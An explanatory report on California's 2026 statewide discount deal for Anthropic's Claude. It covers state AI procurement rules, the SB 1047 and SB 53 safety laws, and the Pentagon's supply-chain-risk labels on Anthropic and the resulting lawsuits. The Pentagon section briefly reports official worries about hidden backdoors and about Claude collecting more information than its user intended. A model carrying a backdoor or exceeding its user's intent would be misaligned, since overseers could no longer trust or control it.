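# California's June 2026 agreement with Anthropic for half-price Claude

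## Background: California's government, Anthropic and how states buy software

On 29 June 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced an agreement under which every state agency can buy Claude, an AI assistant, at half price from Anthropic, an AI company based in San Francisco. The discount applies to each seat, meaning one named user's paid licence, and is also available to California's cities and counties. Anthropic added free staff training and technical help, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). Anthropic was in open dispute with the federal government at the time, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier that year, as The Next Web noted in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026). Most accounts of the deal describe it as "access", meaning a right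 to buy at a set price. The announcement did not itself install Claude for any staff or require any department to order it.

### The parties

Newsom, a Democrat, has governed California since 2019. The Government Operations Agency, headed by Secretary Nick Maduros, handles the state's internal business, including much of its purchasing. The California Department of Technology (CDT), which negotiates the state's shared technology contracts, is part of that agency, but its director answers to the governor. Under *Section 11545* of the California Government Code (2024), the governor appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the director at will, and the director reports directly to the governor on information technology.

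The director is Chris Given, who is also the state's chief information officer. Newsom appointed him on 29 April 2026, two months before the Claude announcement (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces appointments 4.29.2026*, 2026). Given had been responsible for technology and innovation as a deputy secretary at the Government Operations Agency since 2025. Before that he was product lead for Direct File, the Internal Revenue Service's online tax-filing service, and he spent most of 2016 to 2024 at the United States Digital Service, a federal unit of technologists who work on government software.

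Anthropic develops and sells AI models called Claude. Most people know Claude as a chat window, where an office worker can paste in a long report and ask for a summary, or describe a letter and get a draft. Anthropic's business customers also get Claude Code, which writes and repairs software, and Cowork, which handles longer office tasks.

California had 245,912 active state employees in June 2026, of whom 227,686 worked full time, according to the State Controller's Office's *State Employee Demographics*. That total excludes the California State University. *Controller Malia M. Cohen Publishes 2025 Payroll Data for State Government* (2026), which the office released a month later, reported 267,745 employees in 158 state departments over all of 2025, and another 113,967 at the university. The yearly count is probably higher because it includes people who joined or left during the year. The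 June figure is therefore the better guide to how many state workers might hold a Claude seat at any one time. Neither figure includes city or county employees.

### Seats, usage and the programming interface

Office software used to have a simple monthly price per person. AI assistants are harder to price that way because every question uses the supplier's computing power, and some people ask many more questions than others. On its Enterprise plan for large organisations, Anthropic therefore charges a fixed fee for each seat, which covers only access, and bills for usage separately, as it explains in *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* Anthropic measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that the model reads and writes.

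Because seats and usage are billed separately, a half-price discount on seats alone saves a smaller share of the total bill as usage rises. Tech.co's *What is Claude for Business* lists an Enterprise seat at $20 a month, so seats for a hundred people cost $24,000 a year, or $12,000 at half price. If each person also uses $10 a month of Claude at the full rate, the discount cuts the total annual bill by a third, from $36,000 to $24,000. If each uses $100 a month, as a programmer working in Claude Code might, it cuts the bill by about 8%, from $144,000 to $132,000.

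At the same list price, seats for all 245,912 state employees would cost about $59 million a year, or $29.5 million with the discount, though nobody has proposed buying that many. The discounted total is a little over 0.1% of the roughly $25 billion in wages that state departments paid in 2025, so seats are unlikely to strain a department's budget, but usage charges could.

Anthropic has also sold seats that include an allowance of usage. Its older Enterprise plans did this, though the company is moving those customers to the newer arrangement as their contracts come up for renewal. Its Team plan, for smaller organisations, still includes usage in the seat fee. With annual billing, a standard Team seat costs $20 a month, and a premium seat, which includes more usage, costs $100. Halving the price of such a seat nearly halves the whole bill, at least for someone who stays within the allowance.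 Newsom's office announced California's discount "per seat" and did not mention usage.

Government discounts differ in whether they cover the monthly fee per user as well as usage. *Buy SI*, a price list from the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing arm, gives 40% off tokens for Claude Enterprise but mentions no discount on seats. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached an agreement with California in December 2026, it dropped the monthly fee per user and took 50% off usage, as the company announced in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. A department with many occasional users could prefer a different offer from one with a few heavy users.

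Usage fees also make costs harder to predict, and GSA warns federal agencies that costs can grow quickly without monitoring. Administrators of a Claude Enterprise account can cap spending for the whole organisation or for a single person, and work stops at the cap until someone raises it or a new billing period begins. A customer that wants Anthropic to do all its processing inside the United States, as a public body might, pays 10% more for usage of recent models. According to *What is the Enterprise plan?*, Anthropic's standard minimum is 20 seats for a customer who signs up online and 50 for one who goes through its sales staff. A town hall with a dozen employees could not buy the plan on those terms.

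Some customers do not need seats. They connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface, which lets one program send text to another and get an answer back, and they pay by the token. A department that built a chatbot for the public this way might have thousands of users but no seats, so a per-seat discount would not lower its bill.

### Separate tenders and shared contracts

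For all but small purchases, a public body must write down what it needs, invite suppliers to bid, compare the bids, negotiate terms and sign a contract. It keeps records in case an auditor or a losing bidder asks to see them. This procedure guards against favouritism and waste, but it is slow, and when dozens of departments want the same product, each goes through it separately.

Some buyers avoid the bidding by justifying a purchase from a single supplier. Orange County did this in August 2025, when it awarded Anthropic a three-year, $72,000 contract for Claude licences. Govly, a database of public contracts, lists it as *County of Orange Opengov #MA-060-25011761* (2025). The county still had to negotiate its own contract, as one customer among many.

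A central office can instead do the work once, through what California calls a leveraged procurement agreement. The Department of General Services (DGS), which runs many of the state's shared contracts, explains in its section of the State Administrative Manual, *LEVERAGED PROCUREMENT AGREEMENTS* (2016), that many departments need goods or services for essentially the same functions, and that buying them one department at a time duplicates effort and takes longer. DGS makes its own agreements under *Section 10298* of the California Public Contract Code, which lets its director pool the needs of several agencies and sign contracts on their behalf. State and local agencies may then order from the suppliers on those contracts "without further competitive bidding".

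CDT has set up shared contracts of this kind for AI tools, called Statewide Information Technology Shared Services, or SITeS. It told departments about them in a notice, *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026), on the same day Newsom announced the Claude agreement. Claude was the first AI productivity tool available to all state agencies through SITeS. CDT designed the contracts for low-risk uses in what it calls general office productivity, such as drafting, summarising, research and organising data.

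The most obvious benefit of a statewide agreement is that it saves time. In CDT's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), Tiffany Angulo, the CDT deputy director in charge of technology procurement, said that one agreement lets departments concentrate on using the tools "instead of navigating a lengthy procurement process". The federal government took the same approach a year earlier, when GSA put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a purchasing schedule with terms already set. Agencies would otherwise usually have spent months negotiating their own terms, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

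### Why the price falls, and why nobody has to buy

In *Leveraged Procurement Agreements*, DGS attributes the lower prices on shared contracts to the state's buying power and volume. A supplier will take less per unit if it expects to sell more units. It also spends less on selling, because one negotiation with the state replaces many with separate departments, counties and cities. Judging from how Anthropic prices its Enterprise plan, an AI company may have a further reason to discount seats in particular. If a seat covers only access, halving its price adds nothing to the company's computing costs, and every new user brings in usage fees. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's Head of Americas, gave a different motive in the governor's announcement, "a real responsibility to our home state".

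Expected volume isn't necessarily promised volume, though. A shared contract fixes the price and terms of any orders departments place, but whether they must use it depends on the contract. Under the State Administrative Manual, a leveraged agreement is optional unless the state has marked it as mandatory. DGS uses the term "statewide contracts" for a particular class of agreements, most of which are mandatory for state departments, according to its *Statewide Contracts*. A department that needs a product covered by a mandatory contract has to buy it through that contract.

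The SITeS contracts are optional. State and local bodies "may utilize" them, according to CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*. A department can choose another assistant or none, and a department that wants Claude at that price still has to find the money and follow the state's purchasing rules. CDT similarly warns that a listing in its online catalogue of AI tools, the *CDT Procurement Exchange*, is not approval to buy or use anything.

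Even so, Given told Politico that "a lot of departments are going to switch their usage to this contract," a remark PYMNTS repeated in *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude*. His forecast was about departments already using Claude at least as much as new ones. If existing customers move to the cheaper contract, the state saves money without more employees using Claude. The number of agencies entitled to buy Claude is therefore poor evidence of how widely California's government uses it. Orders and active users would be much better evidence.

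### Three classes of public buyer

The phrase "all state agencies, cities and counties" covers bodies with very different relationships to the governor. CDT sorts them into three classes, and rules that bind one class may be only advisory for another.

Executive-branch state entities are the departments, agencies, boards and commissions under the governor's direct authority. They include the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Department of Health Care Services, which runs the state's Medicaid programme. These are the bodies Newsom can command when he issues an executive order about AI. Before buying anything through SITeS, they must assess the risks of the planned use in writing.

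Other state entities do not answer to the governor. The State Controller, for example, is elected and runs the office independently. CDT also puts public colleges and universities in this group, including the California State University, whose more than 100,000 employees are not counted in the workforce figure of 245,912. These entities can order from the SITeS contracts, and CDT encourages but does not require them to assess the risks first.

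Local governments are the third class, and CDT takes a similarly light approach to them. They include California's 58 counties and several hundred cities, each with its own elected leaders, budget and purchasing rules. State law on shared contracts also covers special districts and schools, although DGS tells local agencies to check each contract's instructions to see whether they can use it. The state's bidding may not satisfy a city's own rules. *TDDC MSA User Instructions* (2022), which DGS wrote for an optional consulting contract, leaves each local agency to decide whether ordering from the contract is consistent with its own procurement policies. A county that wants Claude at the state's price may still have to convince its purchasing office that the state's negotiation meets the county's requirements.

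## California's AI rules and first AI purchases, 2023 to 2025

California's government began preparing to buy generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content on request, almost three years before the Claude agreement. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-12-23*, signed on 6 September 2023, set tasks and deadlines for his departments. They had 60 days to report on the most promising uses and the risks. By January 2024 the Government Operations Agency, CDT, DGS and the state's cybersecurity centre had to issue guidelines on buying and using the technology. CDT had until March 2024 to set up "sandboxes", closed-off computing environments for testing products safely. By July 2024 every agency under the governor had to consider running a pilot, and new contract terms were due by January 2025.

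The order covered the state as a buyer of AI and placed no duties on the companies that make it. It applied only to bodies under the governor's authority, and Newsom specified that it did not allow local governments to spend state money on generative AI. He issued another order on government efficiency in July 2025 and a further one on AI in March 2026. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (California Governor's Office, 2026) describes the March order.

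### Purchasing rules and one-dollar trials

The California Government Operations Agency published the guidelines in March 2024, about two months late, as *State of California GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024). They separate "intentional" purchases, where a department sets out to buy generative AI, from "incidental" ones, where the AI comes as part of something else. For example, a department that hires a firm to run a public health campaign might find that the firm makes its posters with AI. To catch such cases, every request for bids had to tell bidders to disclose any generative AI, however small the contract.

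A department that did want to buy AI had to take more steps than it would for other software. It had to identify a business need, have its chief information officer evaluate the risks, and consult CDT, which supplied an assessment for the purchasing file. It could not use any of the simplified buying methods that skip a written solicitation. The contract had to include special provisions on AI, and CDT had to review any later amendment that added new AI or changed the level of risk. These steps applied even when a department ordered from one of DGS's shared contracts, which let it buy without running a full tender.

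The first trials began two months later. Using a method Newsom introduced in 2019, departments had described problems and asked companies to propose solutions instead of specifying a product. According to the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024), the state chose Accenture, Deloitte, Ignyte, INRIX and SymSoft. Each company received $1 to test its ideas for six months in CDT's sandbox, using publicly available data. The problems were highway congestion, pedestrian and cyclist safety, a tax call centre, health facility inspections, and access to public benefits for people who do not speak fluent English.

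The five companies built their tools on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, so none of the large AI developers had to contract with the state directly. Nick Maduros, who then ran the Department of Tax and Fee Administration and now heads the Government Operations Agency, said in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024) that taxpayers were risking a dollar per company. Officials had no estimate of what the tools would cost if they worked. Maduros's department had taken more than 660,000 calls from businesses the previous year, and it planned to test the software on recorded calls before using it on live ones.

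### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

That summer the Legislature debated whether to regulate the companies that build the models. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", a plan for testing a model and preventing it from contributing to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. In the version before the Assembly in July 2024, the state could sue a company whose plan was inadequate even if nobody had been harmed, and a new Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance on what the plans should contain.

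Anthropic did not support that version. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but argued that nobody yet knew how best to do so. The company had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It feared that regulators with less experience would order the wrong precautions. It proposed that companies write and publish their own plans, and that the state act before any harm only in narrow cases, chiefly when a company failed to publish or follow its plan or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened, a poor plan would count against the company in court. Anthropic also wanted to drop the new division and extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days.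 It promised its support only if legislators adopted all of its amendments.

They adopted some, including the removal of the division. On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) still objected to the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It also worried about the Government Operations Agency, which had inherited some of the division's powers and could set binding requirements for the private auditors who would check developers' compliance. Amodei laid out the arguments on each side and did not ask Newsom to sign.

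Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Large models would face strict standards even for basic tasks, because the standards did not depend on whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

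The state's purchasing guidelines were already closer to what Newsom wanted. A department had to assess how it planned to use an AI product, so the same model could raise few concerns when used for drafting and many more when used in decisions about someone's benefits. This approach suits a buyer, who knows the intended use, but it is harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, who has to decide on safeguards before millions of customers find their own uses for it.

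### Contract terms and the first contracts

In December 2024 DGS and CDT asked technology companies to comment on draft contract language for generative AI. *DGS Alerts Tech Vendors to New GenAI Rules in State Contracts*, an article by the trade journalist Dennis Noone, lists what the draft contained. The general provisions covered disclosure, responsible use, ownership of training data, and what a contractor may do with the state's data. Special provisions covered security and the confidentiality of prompts, which are the instructions and material a user gives a model. If an employee pastes a taxpayer's letter into a chat window, the supplier receives the letter, so the contract has to settle what the supplier may do with it.

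The final version also narrowed what bidders had to disclose. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) requires a bidder to notify the state if it will deliver generative AI, or if its own use of AI will materially affect a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. A consultant who uses a chatbot to edit an email would presumably not have to notify the state. DGS abolished the separate disclosure form and put the AI language into the state's general terms and conditions, dated February 2025. A bidder that conceals AI it should have disclosed can be disqualified. If a bidder discloses AI, the department's chief information officer must assess the risk.

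By late April 2025 the one-dollar trials had led to three contracts, which Newsom announced at Accenture's Los Angeles office. Two were for the transport department. Accenture would analyse traffic with OpenAI models supplied by Microsoft, and Deloitte would use Google's Gemini to identify dangerous stretches of road. The third went to SymSoft, whose call-centre tool for the Department of Tax and Fee Administration uses Claude to search more than 16,000 pages of reference material while staff answer taxpayers' questions. The state was therefore paying for a product built on Claude more than a year before its agreement with Anthropic.

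The public evidence for the call-centre tool was thin. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025) credits the tool with shortening the average inquiry during a ten-month pilot, but gives no figure. It says the department wanted help because, at peak filing times, it reassigns about 280 employees from other work to back up the call centre. The state had started nine trials in 2024, counting each company's work on each problem separately, and none of those on language access or health inspections produced a contract in this round.

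The same announcement included two general-purpose assistants. CDT was about to pilot a "State Digital Assistant" in eight departments, and Microsoft was giving state departments a free trial of Copilot Chat. Both were much closer to what California later bought from Anthropic than the three contracts were.

### The efficiency order and the routes open in July 2025

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-30-25* of 15 July 2025 dealt mostly with government efficiency, including faster hiring and a fellowship programme for state employees with ideas for improvement. One paragraph directed CDT to simplify how the state buys technology, develop shared contracts to reduce costs, and set up a marketplace for business tools, including AI. The Government Operations Agency had one month to report on progress.

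Newsom also announced an advisory group of technology executives that day. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom advances government effectiveness and efficiency with new executive order* (2025) lists Coinbase, Anduril, Instacart and Snap among the companies represented, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

Two weeks later, on 29 July 2025, the California Department of Technology (CDT) told departments how they could buy AI assistants in the meantime. Its notice, *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (Tech Alert 25-05), covered off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Departments had four main routes for buying them.

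The first was a cloud contract. CDT had renegotiated its existing contracts with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, which rent out computing power and storage, so that departments could add AI services. Cloud companies resell other developers' models as well as their own, and CDT gave Claude on Amazon's service as an example. A department could therefore buy access to Claude without signing anything with Anthropic. It probably got the model itself, for use in its own software, which is of limited help to an office that wants a ready-made assistant for its staff.

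CDT had also opened a Private Cloud Marketplace at the end of June, an online shop for products it had already checked against state policy. Departments buying there did not have to fill in form 5305-F, the state's risk assessment for generative AI, or any other state paperwork. The 2024 guidelines had required a risk evaluation and a consultation with CDT even for orders from a shared contract. The shop had few AI assistants so far, but departments could ask CDT to add more.

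The third route, for anything the first two did not offer, was a contract with the AI company or a reseller. This took the most work because the department had to follow all the regular AI purchasing rules, complete form 5305-F and include the state's cloud and AI terms. Orange County signed a direct contract for Claude the following month, but as a local government it was not subject to these rules. Lastly, a department could use DGS's Software Licensing Program, which covered some AI products from Google, Microsoft, Adobe and other companies. CDT did not mention Anthropic among them.

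Whichever route it took, a department had to involve its labour relations staff and meet any duty to notify or bargain with unions before it introduced a tool.

CDT promised simpler options, the most important being central contracts negotiated directly with AI companies, from which a department could order "with just a purchase order". CDT described these contracts in one passage as an idea it was exploring and in another as a current effort. It also planned more AI products for the marketplace, wider choice under the cloud contracts, and possibly a state assistant built around California's own data and policies. The SITeS contracts of 2026 closely match the central contracts CDT had promised.

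### The education agreements of August 2025

A week after the alert, on 7 August, Newsom announced agreements with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft to teach AI skills. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI took part. According to *Governor Newsom partners with world's leading tech companies to prepare Californians* (California Governor's Office, 2025), the programmes would be open to more than two million students at public high schools, community colleges and the California State University. Google offered courses for students and teachers, Adobe its creative software, and IBM its online training platform. Microsoft had already run training for community college faculty, including on Copilot.

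The companies charged neither the state nor the schools, and schools could decline. Free access still has commercial value for the companies, because students and teachers who learn on a company's tools may keep using them. But the agreements were about education and did not give state departments a new way to buy software for their own staff.

### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to work out how California should regulate the most advanced AI models, usually called frontier models. Its leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The group released a draft report for public comment in March 2025 and the final version in June.

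Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) emphasized transparency most in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They recommended that developers tell the public about their models' risks, safety testing, security and how they obtain training data, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). They also recommended that outsiders assess the risks. Cuéllar, Li and Chayes later described their approach as "trust but verify".

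Wiener wrote a new bill on these lines, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An example is a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. The main duties are these:

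- A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
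- Large developers must regularly send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including models they have not released.
- Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against employees working on safety who report serious dangers.

A large developer that breaches its reporting duties, makes such a false statement or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

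SB 53 does not really answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it adds a test of the company's size. But it demands less of the companies it selects than SB 1047 would have. A developer chooses its own precautions, discloses them and must follow them. This burdens a developer less than meeting a standard set by the state, so a crude threshold does less harm. The law follows the expert group less closely on outside assessment, since a large developer must describe how it uses third parties but does not have to be audited.

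The law also requires CDT to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. CDT will do this while negotiating contracts with some of those companies. SB 53 does not connect its requirements to state purchasing. For example, it does not bar a company that breaks the law from selling to the state.

Anthropic backed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It argued that the bill would require by law what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and so prevent competitors from cutting back on safety and disclosure to get ahead. It also asked for more detail about testing and for regulators to have the power to update the rules as the technology changes. Amodei told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic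 Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the company had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise tests written into law could quickly become outdated.

SB 53 does much of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. It has companies write their own safety plans, penalizes them for misrepresenting those plans, sets the 15-day deadline and creates no new regulator. It omits liability for developers whose poor safety plans contribute to a catastrophe, which Anthropic had then called the core of its proposal. The overlap meant that Anthropic could support the bill without changing its own practices much, but it does not show that Anthropic wrote the law's terms, since the governor's own experts had also recommended disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December Anthropic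 became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

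## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk label on Anthropic, 2026

While Anthropic was preparing to comply with SB 53, it was negotiating with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over what the military could do with Claude. The negotiations broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court. It won in California in August, which removed one label, but lost in Washington in September, which left the other in place.

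### The contract terms

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the approvals Anthropic received in those years. They include a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

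The rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without human oversight. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

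In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put similar language into every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

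Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to act lawfully would not protect Americans much, because AI had made things possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about them than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

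The Pentagon replied that military policy and legislation already covered Anthropic's concerns, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. It also objected to a supplier having any say over operations. Hegseth told Amodei in person that the concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Michael later testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, the Pentagon's objection is reasonable, because a commander could hardly pause an operation to get a company's permission.

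OpenAI and xAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic did not, and at a meeting on 24 February Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what the government considers essential. The second threat implied that Anthropic's product was essential, although the first implied that it was too dangerous to use. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

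### Two announcements and two labels

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used his social media platform to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a directive that told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and barred every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

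Federal agencies began to comply that day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the State Department soon followed. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the same time. In a memo that the press obtained, Amodei told employees that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

Hegseth signed the formal paperwork afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The paperwork relied on two laws with similar wording.

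Congress passed Section 3252 of Title 10 of the United States Code because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant faults in military technology. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of troops. The label barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for those systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Section 3252 applies only to the Pentagon and gives Hegseth no power over other agencies' purchases or a defence contractor's unrelated business.

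Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply-chain risk also begins with sabotage and malicious functions, but then adds "extract data, or otherwise manipulate", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" became important in court. In its petition of 9 March, Anthropic (2026) said the Pentagon had applied this label to all Anthropic products and services that count as a "covered article" or form part of a "covered procurement", the law's terms for the technology and purchases it governs. The label took effect immediately and had no end date.

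The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the whole department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

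Anthropic could not challenge both labels in one lawsuit. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while a company can contest a Section 3252 label in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March.

### The California case

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled first, on 26 March. Her injunction stopped the government from enforcing Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive or the Section 3252 label while the case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". The government's measures looked to her like a punishment. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

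The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to another supplier by lawful means. The order also did not affect the Section 4713 label, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished from the one Lin had blocked in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. According to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer insisted after the injunction that the ban still stood. This was largely true of the Pentagon's own purchases.

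The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin continued with the case in the meantime, and on 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on most of its claims.

Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The official case for the label consisted almost entirely of a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had been hostile in the press and that its leadership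 had once questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

Anthropic answered the technical claims with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The model does not change on its own, and a new version has to replace it completely. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and was arguing instead that it might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart, and that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism.

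The government argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. But the two restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody in the Pentagon had recorded a security concern. Hegseth first mentioned the label after the dispute had reached the newspapers. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

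This email is probably the most damaging evidence against the government. The government told Lin that it feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed, so it can't explain the email by saying that new terms would have resolved its distrust. On that theory, Michael was close to signing a deal with a company he believed might sabotage the military. Lin also cited the government's interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it in April, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

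Lin found further faults in how Hegseth had used Section 3252:

- The law is about covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly during contract negotiations.
- Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He asserted that none were available but gave no explanation.
- Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. This one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.
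- The government gave Anthropic no warning and no chance to respond, which violated its right to due process under the Fifth Amendment.

The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and it conceded that no statute allowed the order. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. The ruling permanently blocked the Section 3252 label but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported.

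The America First Policy Institute, a research group that supports Trump's policies, thought Lin had underestimated the military's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the Pentagon faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin allowed it to do, but a weaker reason for a label designed for saboteurs. The government's best answer was that it also needed to keep Anthropic out of other contractors' work. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already appeared to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not raised the point.

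Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The Washington case

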